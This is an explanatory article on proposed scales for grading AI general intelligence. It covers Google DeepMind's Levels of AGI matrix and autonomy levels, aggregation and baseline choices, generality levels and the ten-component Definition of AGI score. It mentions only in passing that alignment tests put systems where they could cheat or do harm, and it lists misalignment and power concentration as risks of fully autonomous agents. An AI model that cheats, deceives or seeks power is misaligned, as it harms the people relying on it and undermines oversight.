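# Criteria for classifying AI systems into levels of general intelligence

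## What it takes to grade an AI system's general intelligence

Researchers roughly agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of cognitive work people can do, but they disagree about how much of that range a system must cover, how well, and compared with whom. Since 2023 several organisations have proposed scales of named, ordered levels in place of a single threshold. A system's level depends on how capable it is and how broad its abilities are. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the best-known scale. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has published nine more, each for a different ability.

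### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that machines able to run factories and armies without people would destabilise relations between rival states. He used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious or copy the brain.

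The people who spread the term did not know his paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel was lukewarm about the name, pointing out that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means.

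In the definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from Goertzel and Pennachin's book, an AGI has some self-understanding and self-control, solves complex problems in many contexts, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. Goertzel and Pennachin cared about learning new work, whereas Gubrud cared about replacing people at existing work. Current scales still address both concerns, which call for quite different tests.

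### From one threshold to levels

More definitions of AGI followed, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine of them in *Position*. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free 10,000-line program. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day already qualified because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, was therefore an AGI by their definition but far from one by OpenAI's, so people could agree on what it could do and still disagree on whether it was an AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that executives of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia named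 no definition or test when they declared in September 2026 that AGI was here.

A single threshold also gives the same grade, "no", to every system below it, from a spelling checker to one that narrowly misses. The threshold is usually set at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point" in Musser's (2026) *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

Morris and colleagues based their solution on a standard for automated driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first published in 2014, sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The most important boundary is between level 2, where the human still performs part of the driving, and level 3, where the system performs all of it while engaged. The levels describe minimum capabilities and have no legal force of their own.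 One car can operate at different levels, depending on which feature the driver has switched on. Engineers and regulators can use the levels to discuss a car without first agreeing on whether it "drives itself".

The levels used for automated driving are only a partial model for grading general intelligence. Driving is one task, and an engineer can list its parts: steering, braking, accelerating, and watching the road. A car's level depends on which parts the car does and which the driver does. The driving levels therefore mainly measure autonomy, which is how much of a task a system carries out without human direction, and a highly automated car may still drive badly. Cognitive work can't be broken into a similar list, and a chatbot's user mostly wants to know how good its answers are. Scales for AGI therefore have to measure skill across a very wide range of tasks, usually by comparison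 with people. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because the owners of a very capable system may still choose to limit what it does without human direction.

### Depth, breadth and uneven ability

Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. Musser illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Google DeepMind's scale combines the two dimensions in a matrix. They are not fully independent, because generality can't be measured without first setting a performance threshold, and a lower threshold makes a system look more general. Morris and colleagues made this point in their reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. For example, a model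 that attempts any coding or mathematics problem but often gets it wrong is general only if the threshold is low.

Levels rank AI systems in order but don't measure the gaps between levels, just as finishing places in a race don't show how many seconds separated the runners. The step from level 1 to level 2 may be far easier than the step from level 2 to level 3. A forecast that extends a straight line through the dates at which AI reached past levels therefore assumes equal steps, and the scale gives no basis for that assumption.

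Most current systems also have a jagged profile, a mix of very strong and very weak abilities. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) traces the word to a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which reported a field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The unevenness persists in the newest models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about images, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. With three tries at each question, GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight, solved 83.4% of the questions on fine visual distinctions and 27.5% of those on counting.

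Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Burnell and colleagues note that a test of a system's memory for historical events measures its searching instead if the system can search the internet. Image tests have a similar flaw when the wording of a question gives the answer away, since a model can then score well on vision without using the image. Su and colleagues screened out questions that a reader could answer from the text alone.

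### Five choices behind every grade

The designers of a scale have to decide which tasks to include, which people to compare the system with, what score each level requires, how to combine the scores, and under what conditions to run the test. Each choice can change the grade a given system receives.

Grading an AI system's general intelligence requires choosing which tasks to test. Most definitions leave out physical work, but Marcus's kitchen test includes it because a cook needs a body. A list restricted to economically valuable work may miss abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence. Morris and colleagues insist on including metacognition, the ability to know and manage one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help. They also concede that nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do, and propose a "living" benchmark, a standard set of test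 tasks that testers keep adding to.

New tasks are needed because of saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. To guard against this when building *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) assembled 544 questions that are easy for people, and kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel had got it wrong at least once. Su and colleagues likewise dropped questions that the models had mastered. Scores on such tests reflect the hard cases that remain, so they are a poor guide to the share of ordinary requests a model gets right.

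The comparison group matters just as much. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Morris and colleagues would compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its English writing against that of literate, fluent speakers. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that drafts contracts better than half of that sample may still be worse than nearly every lawyer. For any given group, the baseline also depends on the questions. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people answered 80.3% of the original 315 seed questions correctly and 90.8% of the 136 that survived into the exam. The second figure is higher because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four people solved, as well as those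 found to be flawed or ambiguous.

That baseline also shows why designers need to choose the score for each level carefully. A model that got 90% of the exam right would sound close to mastery but score slightly below the human average. Designers can define levels by percentage correct, by percentile among people, or by an expert's judgement that a system fits a written description, and these methods can give different results. For a general system, they must also decide what share of tasks it has to pass at a level to earn that level. Morris and colleagues expect this share to be very high but below 100%, since people also perform unevenly across tasks, and they decline to give a figure.

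An aggregation rule turns many scores into one grade. Kelly and colleagues show how much hangs on it, even within a single test. Their questions come in families of four close variants, and the strictest measure covers four tries at each variant, sixteen answers in all. The five best models scored as follows:

| Rule | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| At least one of the sixteen answers is right | 100% |
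| A single try at a single question is right | 96% to 98% |
| All sixteen answers are right | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The measured average in the bottom row is much higher, so the models must fail repeatedly on certain questions and almost never on the rest. Across all 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The human figure of 90.8% can be compared only with the middle row, because each person answered a question once.

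The rule for combining scores matters even more across different abilities. An average lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another, a minimum does not, and a "most tasks" rule does not account for how bad the failures are. GPT-6 Astra's overall score on HumanSightBench is 65.6%, which hides its trouble with counting. That score is an average over questions, 70.9% of which come from two of the seven categories, reading text and interpreting structured images. A minimum rule would give the model 31.7%, its score in its weakest category.

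Test conditions can change a result more than any of this. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that a system has to work out without instructions. The setups differed in their harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The higher score came with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues would grade the whole system, including its tools, rather than the model alone, because people use the whole system. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, similar to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

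Some researchers argue that people in the human baseline should be allowed the same tools as the system. Kelly and colleagues gave their models no tools, so they allowed human participants pen and paper or a plain scratchpad but banned calculators and web search. Morris and colleagues add that a fair comparison sometimes includes technology. For example, a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace. The comparison should also account for time. A system that fixes a bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, but a score based only on correctness would rank them equally.

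### What the scales grade

Five criteria recur across the schemes, and most schemes cover only some of them.

- Domain performance is skill in a recognised field such as law or mathematics. A test would give the system and a stated group of people the same work and compare the results.
- Adaptation is learning something new. A test would set the system a task unlike anything in its training and measure how quickly it gets good at it.
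- Creativity, on a common definition, is producing things that are both novel and good. A test would have judges rate the output for both, though Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge quality objectively and would rather test contributing abilities, such as switching between ways of thinking.
- Self-improvement is the ability to help build better AI, a possibility that Gubrud already discussed in 1997. A test would hand the system real AI research and check whether the AI that results is better.
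- Alignment is acting in line with human intentions and values. A test would put the system where it could cheat or do harm and record what it chooses.

Alignment is a propensity, something a system tends to do, while the other four are abilities. Testing a model's skill at chemistry, for example, would not reveal whether it helps people indiscriminately.

The schemes fall into six kinds. Human-percentile levels place a system by the share of people it outperforms. Psychometric scores add up points across categories borrowed from human intelligence testing. Expert-rated scales rely on specialists to match systems to written descriptions. Tests of learning are designed to measure how well a system masters unfamiliar tasks, rather than what it already knows. Ladders of work name their levels after the jobs AI can take over, up to AI researcher. Lists of feats are the simplest, since they record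 only whether a system has done each thing. This makes them suitable for bets and contracts, where an outsider must be able to check the result.

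## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind posted the first version of "Levels of AGI" in November 2023, published it at a machine learning conference in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. They wanted to give developers, regulators and the public a common vocabulary for comparing systems, assessing their risks and describing progress in AI. The paper gives definitions and examples but no test, so every placement on the scale, including those in the paper, is an estimate.

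### Six principles for a definition

The scale rests on six principles that Morris and colleagues drew from their review of earlier definitions. The first is that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a programmed computer that literally has a mind, but scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness, so nobody could apply that definition. Gubrud's comparison with the complexity of the human brain also concerns how a machine works, and language models have succeeded without learning as people do. On this scale, a system can be an AGI without consciousness, feelings or human-like thought. Morris and colleagues allow that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may one day provide measures of internal processes worth adding.

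"Levels of AGI" requires a definition of AGI to cover both generality and performance, since some of the definitions it reviews require breadth but don't specify how well a system must perform.

Morris and colleagues grade systems on cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. Robots lag behind software, so requiring a body would lower the grade of a system that could do every kind of desk work. They concede that some cognitive tasks may need knowledge that only a body can gather, in which case robotics would become part of the path to AGI. In their view, physical skill adds to a system's generality but isn't necessary for it. They do treat metacognition as necessary, because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance, so a general system has to be able to learn new skills after they have finished building it.

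"Levels of AGI" argues that a system's level should depend on the tasks it can be shown to do, whether or not anyone deploys it. By this standard, a laboratory could have an AGI that it has never released. If AGI were instead defined by how many jobs AI had replaced, its date would depend on employment law, public acceptance and safety decisions, none of which affect what the system can do. Morris and colleagues say only that no public system has reached the level they consider closest to the usual meaning of AGI.

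The fifth principle is ecological validity, meaning that test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, including social and artistic activities as well as paid work. AI researchers tend to prefer automated tests, which can fail to measure the skills people would want from an AGI. However, open-ended tasks often need human judges, which makes testing slower and the results harder to reproduce.

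Finally, a definition should describe a path and not a single endpoint. The authors intend each level to have its own tests, list of risks and account of how people would work with systems at that level. They also use the levels to classify rival definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs matches level 1. Legg's own definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, matches level 2. So does a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can make $1 million within months. The definition in OpenAI's charter matches level 4.

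### The matrix

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by six levels of performance and two categories of breadth. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. The examples are theirs and mostly date from 2023.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
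|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that farms tasks out to people |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | the grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
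| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | none yet; this would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

The 2025 revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the same threshold. The new name comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI.

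A system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but it may be Expert or Superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues would like developers to publish this mix of levels in each model's documentation, since the overall level does not show it. The mix can also matter for safety, as in their example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

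Level 1, Emerging, compares the system with unskilled people, while every higher level compares it with adults who have the skill in question. For translation from Japanese, a system reaches level 1 by doing slightly better than people who know no Japanese, but to reach level 2 it must match the median person who knows the language. A system that can translate only fifty words and one that translates better than 45% of people who know Japanese are both at level 1, so a system can improve a great deal without leaving that level.

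"Levels of AGI" is inconsistent about which group of people it compares systems with. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system makes better pictures than most people can draw. By the paper's own rule, an Expert system would have to beat nine out of ten people who can draw. DALL-E 2 may well have done that in some styles, but a comparison with most people doesn't establish it.

Two of the principles also conflict in the case of DALL-E 2. Morris and colleagues think the system's level in practice may have been only Competent, because most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work, and some people made money selling prompts that did. A definition based on potential would rate the system on what a skilled user can get from it, while ecological validity favours what an ordinary user gets. They also say that benchmarks should approximate performance in use. A tester would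 have to choose which kind of user to model before assigning a level.

Percentiles work best when people's abilities vary widely. Most adults can add two small numbers or read a clock face without error, so the 50th and 99th percentiles are the same perfect score, and no system can beat everyone on accuracy. A system could be faster or cheaper, but the matrix doesn't specify speed or cost as a measure. At the top of the scale, there may be nobody to compare the system with. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. They reason that it would outperform all humans at such tasks by definition, but a tester would still need another way to tell whether it did them well.

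### Placing real systems

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, and Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. This rating is now of historical interest, because the 2025 revision kept it, still dated September 2023, without assessing any newer models. The revision also still marked Competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

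In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd applied the levels to models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.3, and concluded that the models had not yet reached Competent. He rated them superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at coding tasks of several hours and at scientific questions with known answers. He thought they were worse than almost everyone at managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also did badly at navigating websites, running a vending machine while someone tried to scam them, learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be. The last two are metacognitive, so Morris and colleagues would give them particular weight.

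OpenAI and its competitors have released several stronger models since then, and some items on that list may be out of date. Google DeepMind's researchers nevertheless reached a similar verdict later in the year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as the Competent level and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". The paper cites recent AI work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain computing problems are, so its verdict takes such results into account. Mathematics was one of the weak subjects in 2023 and is now one of the strongest. Like Todd's verdict, this one is an informed opinion, not the result of a test across a fixed list of tasks.

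### Autonomy and what unlocks it

A separate scale describes how much of the work people hand over to an AI. Older scales of automation measured how much control a designer gives up to the computer. Morris and colleagues look at the relationship between the person and the AI, and they accept the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a system can be highly automated while people keep a high degree of control. Their six levels of autonomy follow, each with the capability they think would probably make it work.

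| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that probably unlocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | the human does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1. Tool | the human controls the task and automates routine parts | revising a text with a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when asked | having a language model summarise documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
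| 3. Collaborator | human and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | the AI leads; the human guides it or does subtasks | using AI to advance protein research | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | the AI works fully autonomously | a personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

"Expert" in the matrix is a level of skill, the 90th percentile, while on the autonomy scale it describes a working relationship in which the AI takes the lead.

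"Unlocking" an autonomy level means making it feasible. People then decide whether to use it, and Morris and colleagues give several reasons for choosing less autonomy than a system could handle. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will need cars without automation, examiners will want to see candidates drive, some people will drive for pleasure, and a human may have to take over when bad weather impairs the sensors. Similarly, the owners of an AGI could use it only as a consultant.

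A narrow system generally needs a higher performance level than a general one to unlock the same autonomy level. The consultant level, for example, probably requires either an Expert narrow system or an Emerging general one. "Levels of AGI" attributes this to the uneven abilities of general systems, which may be Competent or Expert at the task someone consults them about. The paper adds that the three highest autonomy levels may also require good metacognitive and social skills, and it assumes that a fully autonomous system would act in line with human wishes without constant supervision.

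Each level of autonomy brings its own risks. People can lose skills when they rely on AI as a tool, trust it too much as a consultant, and form one-sided emotional bonds with it as a collaborator. An AI that leads the work may displace large numbers of workers. Morris and colleagues list misalignment and the concentration of power as risks only for fully autonomous agents. A regulator who knew only a system's capability level would miss many of these risks, because the same model can summarise documents for one customer and act alone for another.

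The last column has not matched events very closely. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to arrive with Exceptional AGI, and the 2025 revision still described autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". Yet Genewein and colleagues, who place today's models below Competent AGI, cite an AI system that autonomously found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Morris and colleagues foresaw that uneven skills might unlock more autonomy for particular tasks, and this exception now covers a good deal of commercially important work. The unlocking levels are therefore more useful when applied to one task at a time than to a system as a whole.

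Other researchers' ratings also support rating capability and autonomy separately. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the levels of driving automation into an autonomy scale from A.0 to A.5. They put Waymo's self-driving cars at A.4, AlphaGo at A.3 and ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2. ChatGPT-3.5 had the least autonomy of the three, although it could do by far the widest range of tasks.

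### How many tasks are "most"?

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up the test, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, are required. They thought people from many organisations and disciplines should settle these questions together, rather than one laboratory alone.

"Levels of AGI" describes a test that would cover language, mathematics, logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and learning. It would also test metacognition, by checking whether a system can learn new skills, knows when to ask for help and understands what other people are thinking. Designers could borrow from human intelligence tests, but only after checking that these measure the same thing in a machine. The paper leans towards including dangerous skills such as deception and advanced biochemistry, because most such skills also have good uses.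 Testers would have to run those parts in isolation, and publishing them could help someone train a dangerous system.

The most consequential gap is that the paper doesn't set the share of tasks a system must pass, and its wording supports different thresholds. A system reaches a level by its performance on "most" tasks, and can be assumed to have that level if it passes "the majority" of the benchmark. But the authors expect the eventual requirement to be a very high percentage. They also write that a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. On a strict reading, a couple of failures would be enough.

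For example, suppose a test has ten tasks, and a system's percentiles among skilled adults are 99, 97, 95, 92, 88, 70, 60, 55, 40 and 20. It reaches the 50th percentile on eight tasks, the 90th on four and the 99th on one. Even its 20th-percentile performance is presumably better than that of people without the skill, so it is at least Emerging on all ten tasks.

| Rule | Result | Overall level |
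|---|---|---|
| More than half the tasks must pass | eight of ten reach the 50th percentile, but only four reach the 90th | Competent |
| At least 90% of the tasks must pass | only eight of ten reach the 50th percentile | Emerging |
| Every task must pass | the weakest task is at the 20th percentile | Emerging |
| The average percentile decides | the average is 71.6 | Competent |

The system is Competent if the required share is above 40% and no more than 80%, and Emerging if it is higher. Morris and colleagues consider Competent the level closest to most definitions of AGI, so the same system is an AGI in the usual sense if the required share is "more than half" but not if it is "90%".

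The choice of tasks can have just as large an effect. Suppose the task at the 99th percentile is programming, and the designers test four programming languages separately, with the same result in each. The test now has thirteen tasks, and the system reaches the 90th percentile on seven of them, which raises it from Competent to Expert under the "more than half" rule. Splitting programming into eleven languages would produce twenty tasks, eighteen of them at or above the 50th percentile, and the system would be Competent even under the 90% rule. A fixed percentage therefore does little to determine a system's level until someone also decides how finely to divide the work, and there is no natural unit for counting cognitive tasks.

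Compulsory tasks would limit this kind of inflation. If the task on which the system scored at the 20th percentile were learning a new skill, and the designers made it compulsory, the system would stay at Emerging however many programming languages they added. The definition in *Levels of AGI* suggests making such a task compulsory, because it requires a general system's range to include metacognitive tasks. But the paper lists this as an open question and doesn't specify how well a system must do on metacognitive tasks.

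A stricter scheme shows what a complete rule could look like. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), abilities fall into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, each with several sets of tests. The score for a family is the system's worst result on any of its sets:

F<sub>f</sub>(π) = inf<sub>B ∈ B<sub>f</sub></sub> F(π, B)

Here π is the system, f is a family, and B is one of the sets of tests, B<sub>f</sub>, for that family. The system reaches a level only if its score in every family meets the threshold for that level. Adding more programming tests can never raise its level under this rule, because a new test can lower the worst result but not improve it. If each of the ten tasks above were a family, and the threshold for Competent were the 50th percentile in all of them, the system would be Emerging. A weak score in one family, or one badly designed test, can keep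 an otherwise excellent system at a low level. Designers must still choose the families and a threshold for each.

The same gap affects judgments of real systems. Todd lists things that the models of early 2026 did worse than almost anyone, and infers that the models were not yet Competent. The inference is sound if the level requires competence in a very high share of cognitive work. If a bare majority is enough, a critic would also have to show that the failures make up at least half of that work.

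### Breadth as a matter of degree

The matrix has six rows but only two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees. Forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is, but the general column covers everything from a chatbot with a few dozen uses to a machine that can do all human cognitive work.

The criticism applies more to the matrix's columns than to the definition of generality behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be larger or smaller, but the matrix classifies each system as either narrow or general. AlphaGo, which plays one game, is in the same narrow column as Alexa, which sets timers, plays music and answers questions.

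Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality above a null level, G.0, for a system that can't perform a task in any domain.

- G.1: the system masters one specific task, such as a single game, and can't transfer the skill even to closely related tasks.
- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it operates successfully in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
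- G.4: it operates successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

On this scale, AlphaGo is at G.1 and a Waymo car is at G.2, because driving combines several related tasks. This improves on the matrix, which would classify both as narrow. The scale distinguishes less well between broader systems. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model that could also operate a computer, both receive G.3. So would any system competent in three domains or thirty, as long as these are not a majority. Most of the systems in dispute between 2023 and 2026 fall within that range, so the scale would not separate them.

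The new levels also have the same counting problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say what counts as a single domain, and the step from G.3 to G.4 depends on a "majority" of domains that nobody has listed. As in the ten-task example, a designer could move a system from G.3 to G.4 by dividing programming into several domains.

The standard of performance also changes between levels. The two lowest require mastery, while the next two require only that the system operate successfully. A program that plays one game fairly well falls short of G.1 because it hasn't mastered the game, while a chatbot that does many things fairly well reaches G.3. The definitions set no threshold for either "mastery" or "successfully".

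The ten percentiles show how much the missing thresholds matter. Suppose each task stands for a different domain and the ten together cover all human cognitive work. If success means reaching the 90th percentile, the system succeeds in four domains and is at G.3. With a threshold at the 50th percentile, it succeeds in eight and is at G.4. With a threshold at the 20th, it succeeds in all ten and is at G.5, the level of a fully general system. The five levels correct the matrix's all-or-nothing treatment of breadth, but they can't definitively classify a system without performance thresholds, which the matrix already has.

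A designer could combine the two by reporting how many tasks a system passes at each threshold. The system in the example passes 80% of tasks at the Competent threshold, 40% at Expert and 10% at Exceptional. These figures show both depth and breadth without anyone first having to decide what counts as "most" or "general", though they would still depend on the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues come close to this when they ask developers to document the mixture of levels within each model. Burnell and colleagues, who call the Levels a "first step", have since proposed a procedure for measuring a profile of abilities.

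### A company's scale as a public standard

Google DeepMind already uses the scale in its own planning. Shah and colleagues wrote the company's safety plan for systems up to Exceptional AGI. The plan covers conversation, autonomous action, reasoning and some forms of self-improvement, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. Naming a level shows readers how capable a system the proposed safeguards are meant to handle. The plan would no longer cover a system that went beyond the 99th percentile across a wide range of tasks, but no test exists to show exactly when that has happened.

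A regulator or a court would need a more complete standard than the Levels provide. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) scored several definitions of AGI as candidates for public standards. He or she judged that the Levels' link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, that the scale has no set procedure for revision, and that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the definitions. Aguilera Briones compares such cases to a safety standard written by the company it is supposed to regulate, which is suspect even if its technical content is good. The scores are one researcher's own and nobody has repeated the scoring, but the points about procedure are easy to confirm. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers renamed level 4 in a footnote, a harmless change, but they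 could have altered a threshold in the same way.

The meaning of the levels has begun to shift without any formal revision. Morris and colleagues define Competent AGI by the median skilled adult, whereas Genewein and colleagues describe the same level as the median human. Level 5, the highest level, requires a system to outperform every individual, but Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify a year because better tools let people do more, which would otherwise keep raising the human standard.

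Although Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, the difference at the lower end could decide whether a system counts as an AGI. Few adults can draft a contract, read an X-ray or translate Japanese, so a system needs little skill to beat the median adult at any of these. A system that beat the median adult at most cognitive tasks but was worse than the median practitioner at each would be an AGI under the 2026 wording but only Emerging under the original.

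## The ten-part score in "A Definition of AGI"

Morris and colleagues never specified the tasks for their levels or the share of them a system must pass. In October 2025, 33 researchers proposed both in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten components worth 10% each, describes tests for every component, and adds up the points. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, heads the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation in San Francisco. His co-authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, whose five tasks were an earlier attempt at a definition.

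The standard is one well-educated adult, so a system doesn't have to match specialists such as lawyers and surgeons in their own fields. The score excludes physical skills. It also excludes economic value, because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

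### From human intelligence tests to ten components

The components come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on others, so psychologists infer that the tests draw on a shared ability. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed, and divides those into dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items. Almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly. Kevin McGrew, one of its main developers, co-wrote "A Definition of AGI".

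Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory's categories. Their knowledge component draws on two of the theory's broad abilities, and their speed component draws on two or three. They therefore chose the number ten themselves, and the weight of each ability in the total depends on that choice.

They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Component (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
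|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar puzzles, plans, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
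| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, a figure that still circulates.

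A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from images and sound, which the graded version of GPT-4 couldn't process at all. GPT-5's scores are also very uneven. It earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where a model benefits most from vast training data, but only 28 of the other 70.

### How a system earns points

Most components consist of small tests worth between one and four points. In general knowledge, for example, science is worth 2 points. A system gets one point if it earns the top mark in physics, chemistry or biology on the American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school pupils take for university credit. It gets both points if it does so in any two of those subjects. Top marks in further subjects add nothing. Every component has a maximum score, so superhuman skill earns no more than human skill. GPT-5 already had full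 marks in mathematics, for example, so later models cannot score higher in that subject.

The reasoning tests use problems that a system can't solve from habit alone. For deduction (2 points), one sample puzzle describes who knows whom in a small group, and the system must work out which person has a master's degree and comes from Shanghai. The pass mark is 86%, the human level on the test the puzzle comes from. For induction (4 points), the researchers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, grids of shapes in which the test-taker has to infer a pattern and supply the missing piece. They keep two private sets and present them both as pictures and in words. In each format, a system gets 1 point for reaching the 50th percentile of people and 2 for reaching the 90th.

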